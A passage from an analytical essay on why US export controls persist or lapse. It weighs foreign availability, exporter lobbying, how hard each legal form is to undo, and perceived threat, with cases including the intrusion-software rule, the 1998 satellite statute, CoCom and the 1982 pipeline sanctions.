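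During the Cold War the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other, so Washington could put security first at a modest price. Trade with China made the price much higher. In his own summary of the book, *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (2016), Meijer gives four reasons why the United States became less able to restrict what China could get:

- the international body that coordinated controls grew weaker;
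- the technology became commercial and spread around the world;
- China became better at making its own;
- growing trade with China created pressure at home for looser rules.

Only the last of these is the lobbying explanation. The others would have weakened American controls even if no exporter had lobbied, though they also gave exporters better arguments against the controls.

Reviewers of Meijer's book differ on whether firms belonged to the run-faster coalition. Kastner counts them as members, whereas Alter reports that Meijer describes them as pushing in the same direction from outside it, mostly for economic reasons. If officials changed their minds about security independently of the firms, the exporters were lucky to have their support, and their own organising may have had little effect.

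Alter also doubts that the coalition's arguments were new. Critics had attacked unilateral controls in the 1960s and pointed to foreign supply since the 1970s. She thinks the policy failures of the 1970s and 1980s made officials more willing to listen. She gives much of the credit for later reform to Robert Gates, who challenged the hawks in his own department as Defense Secretary. But Gates held that post from 2006 to 2011, so his support can help explain the Obama administration's reforms but not the looser computer limits of the 1990s.

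In 2016 Meijer wrote of the "hopelessness of containment". Six years later the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Leung (2023) points out in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition* that it did so even though many American chip firms profited from selling to China and had lobbied against such restrictions before. Exporter pressure can't by itself explain why policy turned against the exporters. Alter observes that Meijer did his research when the Commerce, State and Defense Departments were unusually united behind reform, and that the hawks' view never went away.

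The division was more complex by the Biden years. Sinkkonen and Haar, in *The United States, China, and strategic Technologies*, identify three coalitions. One wanted to keep engaging with China, another wanted to use strategic technologies as weapons in great-power competition, and a third wanted to cut selected ties while keeping others. The paper finds that the third approach dominated.

### The intrusion-software rule

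The control that best fits the lobbying view threatened the people who defend computers. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries to their control list on intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. The entries covered the platforms that deliver and command such software, the technology for making or using those platforms, and the technology for developing intrusion software.

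The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within a few months, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware US Finally Enacts Intrusion Software Rule*. This time BIS waited until 20 May 2015 and then published only a draft for comment. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, calls this a break with tradition and says BIS was already concerned about harm to legitimate defensive work.

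The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main objections in almost 300 comments on the draft. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate. Many also said the draft would require licences for ordinary security work and could cripple research.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often writes code that exploits it to prove the flaw is real, then sends the details to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's engineers were abroad, or were foreign nationals working in the United States, the researcher might have been exporting technology for developing intrusion software. A firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them could have faced a similar problem with every foreign client.

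Members of Congress, academics and civil-society groups raised concerns too. The bureau consulted security firms, financial institutions and the government agencies that manage cybersecurity. It never adopted the draft. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the members published a narrower text. The new text limited the hardware and software entries to "command and control" tools, which are easier to link to malicious use. It also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only provide basic software updates.

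BIS adopted this text in October 2021, together with a new licence exception for cybersecurity exports. The exception covers most countries but excludes a few embargoed ones, many government buyers, and most private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters can't use it if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into a system without the owner's permission.

The bureau expected the burden to be small. In 2020 American exporters made 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, under existing list entries that the rule affected. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, went to destinations where the exception would not have applied. But the law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS interim final rule Commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021), called the exception so fact-specific that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau's count also leaves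 out the work a firm must do to establish that it may use the exception.

Two comparisons within the case support the lobbying view. First, the 2015 draft also covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, which attracted far fewer comments, and none of the three main changes of 2017 concerned them. However, a better-drafted entry would also have attracted fewer comments. Second, the 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, and BIS made few concessions in its final rule of May 2022. It clarified who counts as a government buyer, but it refused to widen the exemptions for research or to free exporters from checking whether a foreign collaborator works for a government. It also closed a loophole that would have let an exporter add encryption to an intrusion tool and ship it under the licence exception for encryption.

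The objectors delayed the control for a long time and narrowed it, but it still took effect in March 2022. They succeeded partly because officials had doubts of their own, and partly because they argued on security grounds, telling the government that its rule would leave computers less well defended. Firms that could complain only of lost sales might have done worse.

### When exporters lose

Computer makers did better with the executive than with Congress. The executive repeatedly raised the limit above which their computers needed a licence, but in 2003 the House narrowly refused to repeal the law behind the control. Satellite makers lost in 1999, when their products went back on the munitions list. In about 2006, arms makers were planning to draft a new export-control law after Congress had strongly resisted earlier proposals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense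 Industry Gears Up for “Phase Two” of Arms Export Control Reform*.

Olson's argument explains why ordinary citizens don't lobby for export controls, but people who work on security for a living can lobby on their behalf, even without a financial stake in the controls. In June 2026 more than 20 national security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to put five AI export-control provisions into the annual defence bill, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). In August another coalition letter, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), asked for stronger controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them.

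Firms also lobby against one another. Leung (2025), in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.-China Free Trade*, examined 58,960 financial filings mentioning China that 11,300 American-listed companies made between 2001 and 2022. He used language models to record whether each firm exported to China, imported from it or invested there, and whether it complained of discrimination or stolen intellectual property. He then linked the firms to members of Congress through lobbying records, and compared the firms' interests with what those members said about trade with China.

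Legislators criticised trade more when the firms lobbying them complained of discrimination or theft. Firms that benefited from trade were less effective at silencing critics, and they failed to get legislators to speak up for trade. Leung's explanation is that stories about Chinese companies stealing technology appeal to voters' sense of fairness, so politicians can safely repeat them. The study measures speeches about trade in general, so it is indirect evidence about export controls, but it suggests that exporters can have money and access and still lose the public argument.

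Some firms may gain when a government treats their industry as a security matter. Leung (2023) studied the 30 largest American-listed chip companies after the United States combined controls on chip exports to China with $52 billion in subsidies for making chips at home. He argues that companies with their own factories could collect a "security rent", income that exists because the state will pay for domestic production. Eleven of the 30 designed chips but paid others to make them, so they lost foreign sales without getting this benefit.

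Leung measured the words that companies used around China and export controls in their reports to shareholders. Companies with factories sounded less pessimistic than those that only do design, especially if they had promised new investment in the United States. This shows a division in an industry that the simplest version of the theory treats as a single group of losers. It isn't evidence that the companies with factories lobbied for the controls, and the subsidies alone might explain the difference in tone.

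Exporters can also become less competitive without any change in the rules. The average time to process a licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, and the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20%, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Only 30% of firms responding to its survey thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines.

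### Does lobbying win exemptions?

Outsiders can't easily test whether lobbying wins export licences, because the applications are confidential. Michael McCaul, as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for sales to blacklisted Chinese companies and denied only 8%. But *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that firms with little chance of approval rarely apply. A high published approval rate is therefore weak evidence of exporters' influence.

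The closest evidence comes from tariffs. After the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, firms could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Congress did not oversee these decisions, and applicants could not appeal. According to Lehigh University, researchers compared 7,015 applications, of which the office had approved 1,022 (about 15%), with the firms' lobbying spending and campaign contributions. In their summary in ProMarket, the researchers report that an increase of one standard deviation in lobbying spending went with a 2.15-percentage-point higher chance of approval. The same increase in contributions to Republicans, the party in power, went with a 3.94-point higher chance.

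These effects are substantial against a base of 15%, but even a well-connected applicant would probably have failed. Firms with more at stake may also have had stronger cases and more reason to lobby. The researchers found no significant link between political connections and exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, which officials handled more openly, with oversight from Congress and an inspector general. Connections therefore seem to have mattered more when decisions received less scrutiny.

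Export licensing is less open than either system, since the Trade Representative published even the requests and decisions on Chinese goods. Several departments review licence applications and can object, but one official can still have a good deal of discretion. When chip companies complained about delays, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told them to call him to have a licence approved, according to people cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That helps companies whose executives can reach him. It may also help the control last, since a company with a licence has less reason to keep fighting the rule.

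## The view that controls last when the law makes them hard to undo

According to the third explanation, whether a control lasts depends mostly on how hard the law makes it to undo. A control that one official imposes by letter or rule can be withdrawn by the next, so it lasts only while the people in office want it. If Congress has written the control into statute, no official can remove it. That takes a new majority in Congress, which takes time to assemble even when few people still defend the control. A statutory control can therefore remain in force after the technology has spread and exporters have organised against it.

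### Ranking the legal forms

A government can put a control into several legal forms, which differ in how many people must agree to end it.

| Form | Who must agree to end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | The bureau that sent it | "Is informed" letters on chip shipments to China |
| Agency rule | Commerce, often with State, Defense and Energy | The computer limits raised between 1999 and 2002 |
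| Executive order | The President | The 1994 order that kept the dual-use rules in force |
| Statute | House, Senate and President, or two-thirds of both chambers without the President | The satellite control of 1998 |
| Treaty | The President, in practice, to leave it; the other parties too, to change it | None of the seven cases |

This ranking of legal forms by how hard they are to undo is approximate. Revoking an executive order takes one signature, while changing a rule may involve several departments. But only the President can revoke the order, and a President has less time for export licensing than a bureau chief. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block the repeal of a statute.

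Treaties are the hardest to rank by how difficult they are to undo. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, so leaving one can take fewer people than repealing a statute. The main deterrent is damage to the country's reputation. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) cites earlier scholars who held that treaties outlast international agreements approved by an ordinary vote of Congress. Export controls offer little evidence on this, since CoCom was informal and Wassenaar leaves licensing to each member.

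A simple model shows how much the number of people might matter. Suppose that ending a control takes the consent of *k* actors, and that in any year each of them is willing with probability *q*, independently of the others. All of them are willing with probability *q*^*k*, so the average wait is

1 ÷ *q*^*k* years.

If *q* is one half, a control that one official can end lasts two years on average, and one that needs the House, the Senate and the President to end it lasts eight. If *q* is 0.9, the figures are 1.1 and 1.4 years, so the legal form hardly matters when nearly everyone wants the control gone. If *q* is 0.1, even a control that one official can end lasts ten years on average, so a control in the weakest legal form can last a long time if officials like it. Real politicians belong to parties and hear from the same lobbyists, so their views are correlated, and a statute adds less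 time than the formula implies.

### Sunset clauses and lapsed authority

Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date or at a set event unless legislators renew it. Supporters of a control then need a majority to keep it, whereas without the clause its opponents would need one to repeal it.

Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe sunset clauses in emergency measures, some tied to a calendar date and others to the end of a national emergency. They suggest that these clauses also affect whether lawmakers compromise enough to pass a law at all. If so, some short-lived controls would never have existed without sunset clauses, and it would be misleading to say that the clauses made them end sooner.

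Presidents used emergency powers to keep the dual-use rules in force after the general export law expired. An expiry date therefore ends a control only if the executive has no other authority for it or no longer wants it. Congress gave the 1998 satellite control no expiry date, and a President who wanted to loosen it could not use emergency powers to do so.

### How satellites became munitions

American companies began using Chinese rockets to launch their satellites in 1990, after the Reagan administration agreed to allow it. The rockets, called Long March, were closely related to China's intercontinental missiles. In January 1995 one exploded while carrying a satellite built by Hughes Electronics, and in February 1996 another destroyed a satellite built by Loral Space and Communications.

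According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair up to 2003, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause of the second failure, so Loral formed a review committee of several satellite companies. The committee met in Palo Alto and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. It gave the Chinese a report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials. Loral said that China had already traced the fault to a bad solder joint and that Loral's engineers had passed on no significant technology. At least three classified government studies reportedly found that the companies' help had harmed national security.

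The Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in October 1996. In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. News reports alleged that Clinton had approved another Loral launch in China over the Justice Department's objections, and that politics had influenced him, since Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Loral denied seeking any favour. *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, in Arms Control Today, notes that the companies' dealings with China came before the 1996 move, but that critics of Clinton's China policy used them against him anyway.

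Congress reversed the move in the annual defence bill, which President Clinton signed on 17 October 1998 (Clinton, *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*). The bill put every satellite on the Commerce list back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999, along with "related items" such as satellite fuel, ground equipment and replacement parts (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*). For launches outside NATO and major allied countries, the Defense Department had to monitor every stage, including technical discussions, and the exporter had to pay for the monitoring.

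The Cox report, the best-known document of the affair, can't have caused the statute because it came later. A House select committee under Christopher Cox approved the report at the end of December 1998 and published a declassified version in May 1999. The report and the penalties that followed may have made members reluctant to repeal the law. Loral agreed to a $20 million fine in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing to $32 million in 2003.

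### What American makers lost

Companies, unions and policy experts campaigned for years to change the law, according to Breaking Defense. By 2012 the executive branch supported the change too. That year the Departments of Defense and State published *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, a study that Congress had ordered in the defence act for 2010. It found that the United States was the only space-faring country to treat all commercial satellites as munitions.

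The re-export rule probably did the most damage. A European firm that put one American part in a satellite needed American permission to sell the whole satellite to a third country, however little the part was worth. The Commerce Department's 25% threshold for American content would normally have exempted such a sale. So foreign makers began to design satellites without American parts. They called these satellites "ITAR-free", after the initials of the munitions regulations.

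The US government almost never refused a sale to a friendly country. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and denied or returned 0.3%, about six licences. American suppliers lost more business because of delay and uncertainty than because of refusals.

The monitoring rules had odd results too. An American company launching from Russia had to guard the table that had held its satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the statute required no monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

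American makers lost sales, but it is hard to say how much of their loss of market share came from the statute. Buyers worldwide order few large satellites. In a year with 25 orders, three contracts shift a country's share by 12 percentage points. Other countries had also become more proficient over the previous 15 years, according to the Defense and State Departments, so some of them would have won sales under any American rule. But the control probably helped them, since each ITAR-free design gave a foreign parts maker a customer.

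Launches of American satellites in China stopped partly for reasons other than the statute. Sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 required a presidential waiver to launch an American satellite on a Chinese rocket, and Presidents issued none between 1998 and late 2003. Further sanctions, over the spread of missile technology, blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001. An operator who wanted a Chinese launch would have had to buy a foreign satellite even if Congress had left licensing with Commerce. Lost sales of parts to allied countries are better evidence of the statute's cost, because neither set of sanctions affected those sales.

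### How long the control outlasted the wish to change it

Satellites and their parts were the only dual-use items that a statute required the President to keep on the munitions list. In April 2012, the Defense and State Departments asked Congress to let him decide which satellites belonged there. The defence act for 2013, which President Obama signed that January, gave him back that authority but still barred exports to China. The departments published new rules in May 2014, and most commercial satellites moved to Commerce Department control that November.

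How long the control outlasted the wish to change it depends on when that wish began.

| Counting from | Until the President regained authority (January 2013) | Until most satellites moved (November 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| The return to the munitions list, March 1999 | 13 years 10 months | 15 years 8 months |
| A House vote to let the President move satellites, June 2009 | 3 years 7 months | 5 years 5 months |
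| The departments' interim report, May 2011 | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Their final report, April 2012 | 9 months | 2 years 7 months |

The first row gives the longest possible estimate because it counts the whole period as delay. Clinton's officials had chosen to put satellites under Commerce in 1996, so the executive's preference was older than the statute. But the estimate is right only if the Bush administration wanted satellites back at Commerce throughout its eight years. That administration imposed new sanctions on satellite exports to China, which gives little support for the assumption.

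The later rows are better documented and show a delay of between nine months and a little under four years before the law changed. The executive then took another 22 months to use its new authority. Defense and State had attached draft rules to their 2012 report, but they still had to publish proposals, take comments and notify Congress. Ending a control by rule can therefore also be slow, and here it took longer than Congress took to act on the final report.

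The statute may have delayed the transfer of satellites to Commerce by much more than a year, because they had already been there in 1996 and might have stayed without it. The Obama administration's wider reform of the munitions list moved aircraft and engines first, in October 2013, and satellites 13 months later. The President had always been free to move aircraft and engines, so the delay looks like only about a year if 1996 is left out.

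### Studies of how long laws and orders survive

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined which significant laws Congress later amended. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than those written by diverse ones. Whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when a law passed, and how far the House and the Senate disagreed at the time, also affected its chances of lasting. According to a summary on the grants website Grantome, Maltzman's later research found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

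*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, distinguishing termination from lesser changes such as restructuring. Both were common, contrary to the usual belief that federal programmes never end. A programme was more at risk when the parties' strength in Congress differed substantially from what it had been when the programme began. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, which studied repeals from 1877 to 2012, similarly found that repeal was more likely when a party won both chambers after a long stretch in the minority.

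The satellite control fits these patterns badly. A Republican Congress passed it under a Democratic President, so it should have been fragile. Yet it lasted six more years after the Democrats, who had spent 12 years mostly in the minority, won both chambers in the 2006 elections. It also lacked some features that *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation on 268,935 provisions of federal law, associates with long life, namely lengthy deliberation and passage well before the end of a session. Congress added the satellite provisions to a huge defence bill within months of the scandal, and Clinton signed it in mid-October of an election year.

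One exception doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but there are reasons to expect export controls to differ. Maltzman and Shipan count any amendment as a change to the original bargain, whether it strengthens or weakens the law. Congress amended the law in 2000 to shorten the waiting period for computer exports, but this didn't end the control. A hostile Congress can also shrink a spending programme by withholding money, whereas cutting a licensing office's budget makes applications take longer and so tightens the control.

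Research on executive orders counts against a simple ranking of legal forms by durability. Lowande and Poznansky examined orders issued between 1937 and 2021 and found that Presidents had never revoked about 75% of them, although any later President could have done so with a signature. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* notes that many were too routine to be worth revoking, and puts the average yearly rate of reversals at 7.8% after a change of party and 7.1% without one.

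Lowande and Poznansky focus mainly on orders whose results a successor can't undo. A President can cancel a policy of selling public land, but the buyers keep the land they bought. Orders with immediate consequences for government property or staff were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked. Changes of party led to reversals mainly among orders without such consequences.

Export controls have a similar asymmetry, though the study doesn't cover them. Officials can reimpose a licence requirement in a day, but they can't recover the machines that firms shipped or the knowledge that engineers shared while it was lifted. Some effects of a control are just as hard to reverse. A European company that had redesigned its satellites without American parts had no need to change them back when the United States relaxed its satellite controls in 2014.

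### The form of the law or the support behind it

Congress tends to pass a control when many of its members strongly want one, and many of those members stay in office for years. A statute may last because its supporters are still in office, in which case an agency rule would have lasted about as long. Ranking legal forms by how long their controls last would then mostly reflect how much support each control had when it began.

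Supporters of the legal explanation can reply that members of Congress write a control into statute when they don't trust officials to keep it. In 1998, Congress overruled an administration that had loosened the satellite rules two years earlier. If support for a control were enough to preserve it, Congress would have had no reason to restrict the President by law.

The Department of Commerce's *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology* records that satellites and technology for the hottest parts of jet engines moved together from the munitions list to Commerce's control in October 1996. The 1998 statute returned only satellites to the munitions list. The comparison shows that Congress changed which list covered satellites, but it can't separate the effect of the statute's legal form from the effect of support for the control, because the scandal concerned only satellites.

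Fast computers make a better comparison. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a chapter of the Cox report, covers both computers and satellites, so both products faced the same Congress and the same worry about China. The executive repeatedly issued rules raising the performance level above which computers needed a licence, while satellites remained under the control set by statute. But computers were also improving much faster than satellites, so officials would have been under more pressure to loosen the computer control whatever its legal form.

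The two computer thresholds are a cleaner test because the same officials wanted to raise both for the same machines. The threshold that a statute protected took about six months longer to raise.

For satellites, the best evidence comes from the years after June 2009, when the House voted to let the President move them off the munitions list. The Senate never took up the bill. By May 2011 the Defense Department, whose technology the law was meant to protect, was also reporting that some of these controls were unnecessary. If the control had been a regulation, the administration could have changed it as soon as the White House and the Pentagon stopped supporting it. The statute stayed in force until January 2013, so its legal form explains at least part of the delay. For the years between 2001 and 2009, it is much harder to tell whether the control lasted because repeal was difficult or because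 too few people in power wanted repeal.

The part of the control that survived in 2013, the ban on satellite exports to China, also can't show whether controls last because the law makes them hard to undo. Congress kept the ban, but Defense and State had themselves proposed a policy of refusing such exports once satellites were back under Commerce, so the executive would still have refused them if the law had left it free to choose.

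## The view that controls follow the perceived threat and bargains between states

Congress and the executive both wanted to keep satellites from China because they saw it as a military rival. According to the fourth explanation, how long a control lasts depends on whether leaders see the target as a threat, unless the target offers something they want more.

Supporters of this view can treat foreign supply, lobbying and legal form as secondary. A government that sees a serious enough threat will pressure foreign suppliers, tolerate its exporters' complaints and ask Congress for any power it lacks. Once it no longer sees that threat, few people will put much effort into defending the control.

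In a simple model, leaders keep a control while

*s* > *c* + *b*

where *s* is the security they think it buys, *c* is what it costs them in lost trade and quarrels with allies, and *b* is the value of what the target would give them to remove it. Suppose they put *s* at 10 and *c* at 6. They will refuse any offer worth less than 4. If the cost rises to 9, an offer worth slightly more than 1 is enough, so a control that has become expensive is also easy to bargain away. The target can raise *b* by imposing a control of its own and then offering to lift it.

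Nobody can observe *s* directly. If researchers infer leaders' fear from the controls they keep, the explanation will fit every case. A fair test needs evidence about that fear that is independent of the controls, such as a war, an invasion or a diplomatic opening. CoCom lasted long enough for several such events to occur.

### CoCom from 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies created CoCom in 1949. Its members included the United States, Japan and most of NATO, and numbered 17 after Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery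 and power-generating equipment.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use.

CoCom lasted 45 years despite being informal, which counts against the view that controls last because of their legal form. But its members could veto one another's sales, so loosening the rules took broad agreement, much as repealing a statute does.

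The threat view predicts that the controls should have tightened when relations with the Communist states got worse and loosened when they improved.

| Period | Events | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | Korean War | Washington pressed for wider controls; CoCom treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union |
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Crises over Berlin and Cuba | Members ended the extra limits on China in 1957 and settled on a narrow embargo |
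| 1970s | US-Soviet détente; Nixon's visit to China | Exceptions rose to thousands a year; members removed most of a second set of extra limits on China |
| 1980s | Soviet war in Afghanistan; martial law in Poland | Washington pressed for wider controls, even on ordinary personal computers |
| 1991–1994 | End of the Soviet Union | Members disbanded CoCom |

Most of the periods fit this view, but the late 1950s and 1960s don't, because the embargo was narrow during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Washington cared more in those years about keeping the alliance together, so it generally accepted its partners' wish for a short list. American fear may have kept CoCom in existence, but the allies had a large say in what it covered.

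China provides a closer test because one committee, CoCom, controlled the same products for both China and the Soviet Union. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces the negotiations over these controls through Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French archives. At the end of the 1960s, CoCom simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but excluded China to hinder its nuclear testing. Japan told Washington in October 1968 that it would not accept stricter controls on computer exports to China. The next month, Britain proposed looser rules for computers not intended for space exploration or weapons. American delegates objected that computers could improve warheads and make missiles more accurate.

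The American position changed after President Richard Nixon began seeking better relations with Beijing. He lifted the total US embargo in April 1971. CoCom's members abolished its China committee in January 1972, a month before Nixon's visit. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from the special list, leaving only computers.

The allies had wanted to sell to China for years before this, so their commercial interest can't explain the timing. Washington's change of attitude explains it much better. The exception made for computers also supports the threat view, since exporters were especially keen to sell them. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka take computers to China as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

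Gong gives commerce a larger role. Nixon also wanted to placate allies who resented American restrictions, and the State Department had argued in 1969 that looser rules would let American firms compete for Chinese orders. In Gong's account, the members' negotiations over sales helped them form a shared view of the danger from China, and the trade eased tensions. If so, exporters may have influenced how much governments feared China, which would mean that fear and lobbying are not independent causes.

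### An embargo that leaked

The Soviet Union evaded CoCom's controls from early on. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and technology. According to Lind and Mastanduno, about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were working on this by the early 1980s, including some sixty at the consulate near Silicon Valley. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

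Western companies willingly sold the Soviet Union some of the technology that CoCom restricted. In 1987 American analysts found that new Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than earlier ones, making them harder for NATO to track. Investigators learned that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines, in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines had gone to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government defended the French sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well".

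It is uncertain how much of the West's lead the embargo preserved. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to four to six years by the mid-1980s. Its calculation relied on documents from a former Directorate T engineer, code-named Farewell.

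These estimates for the 1970s differ by at least a factor of two, although they may not cover the same products. Both measure the size of the lead, which depended on the Soviet economy as well as CoCom. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

If the Defense Department was right, the United States lost about six years of its lead in a decade and would have lost the rest in another seven to ten years at that rate. By that estimate the embargo was failing quickly, but it lasted until the Soviet Union was gone.

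This puzzle can plausibly be explained by the threat view. Officials who feared the Soviet Union took the leaks as a reason to enforce the embargo better, and each discovery of stolen technology made the country look more dangerous. The way CoCom ended also suggests that threat mattered. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, names no target country and includes Russia.

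But the leaks are weaker evidence against the foreign-supply explanation than they seem. Theft and smuggling are slow and risky, and they don't count as foreign availability in the legal sense. The United States and its closest allies made most of the advanced technology that CoCom covered, so the embargo may have lasted partly because the Soviet Union still had no good lawful source.

### Three lessons from Lind and Mastanduno

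Lind and Mastanduno expect technology controls to weaken over time even when the rivalry behind them continues. They draw three lessons from CoCom and apply them to American controls on China.

Their first lesson is that controls grow. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described the policy on China as a "small yard" of critical technologies with a "high fence" around it. American officials also meant to keep CoCom's list short, but three pressures made it longer:

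- Soviet civilian and military industry overlapped, so officials moved from restricting finished products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them.
- Presidents used controls to punish Soviet conduct that had little to do with the technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky.
- Members of Congress publicised embarrassing sales, including Western equipment for the factory that built trucks used in the invasion of Afghanistan, so officials preferred to control too much.

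A longer list is harder to enforce and hurts more of the allies' firms, which then have more reason to cheat. The pressure to expand controls is real, and a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought "every day" to limit the set of controlled technologies. But CoCom's history fits poorly with the claim that a longer list led members to cheat. Discipline declined most clearly in the 1970s, when members requested thousands of exceptions a year, with many of the requests coming from the United States. France also cited détente to excuse its milling machine exports. Falling fear of the Soviet Union seems to have weakened enforcement at least as much as the growth of the list did.

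The second lesson is that the target country gets much of the technology despite the controls. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its factories could not make good use of what they obtained. Installing unfamiliar equipment put managers at risk of missing their production quotas. At one chemical plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the worker to turn the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. Chinese firms, which compete in world markets, have been far better at absorbing foreign technology.

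This is a strong argument about whether controls work, but a weaker one about whether governments will keep them. Western governments kept CoCom for decades, and Soviet backwardness may have helped persuade them that it was working. Chinese progress makes failure easier to see, but when Chinese firms found ways around the American chip controls, the Biden administration tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

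The third lesson is that controls divide allies, and on this point the comparison with CoCom is the most worrying for American policy. The Soviet Union threatened Western Europe and Japan directly, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, so it can retaliate.

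The allies also have no committee like CoCom whose decisions bind them all at once. The United States negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms have used the delays to stockpile chips and chip-making machines. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against creating a new CoCom because they think it would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join.

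### The gas pipeline controls of 1982

At the start of the 1980s, Western European governments were pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union, which dismayed the US government. After Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 he extended the controls on pipeline equipment to foreign firms whose products relied on American technology, so a British company could break American law by fulfilling a contract it had signed in Britain.

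European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, whose country was already losing jobs, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister warned that the policy could be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. The governments threatened retaliation and told their firms to ignore the embargo and deliver the equipment. Reagan withdrew the controls within months.

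American fear of the Soviet Union was rising, so a theory based only on that fear would have predicted a lasting control. In the model, the allies' anger raised *c*, and their defiance reduced *s* because the control could do little if European firms delivered anyway. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

The same allies stayed in CoCom for another 12 years. They accepted limits on technology that could improve Soviet weapons, but they saw the pipeline as a source of fuel and jobs. A control that depends on several governments seems to need a threat that all of them recognise. Legal form also mattered, because Reagan could end the pipeline controls without asking Congress. A statute might have kept them in force longer, with more damage to the alliance.

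### How long economic sanctions last

Researchers have studied many more sanctions than export controls. The dataset in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* contains 399 cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. Governments had lifted more than 73% of them by 2018, although some, such as the Western arms embargoes on China, have lasted for decades. *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a project summary from the Hamburg research institute GIGA, adds that fewer than a third of cases ended with the target giving in completely. These figures imply that governments lifted at least about four in ten sanctions without getting everything they had demanded.

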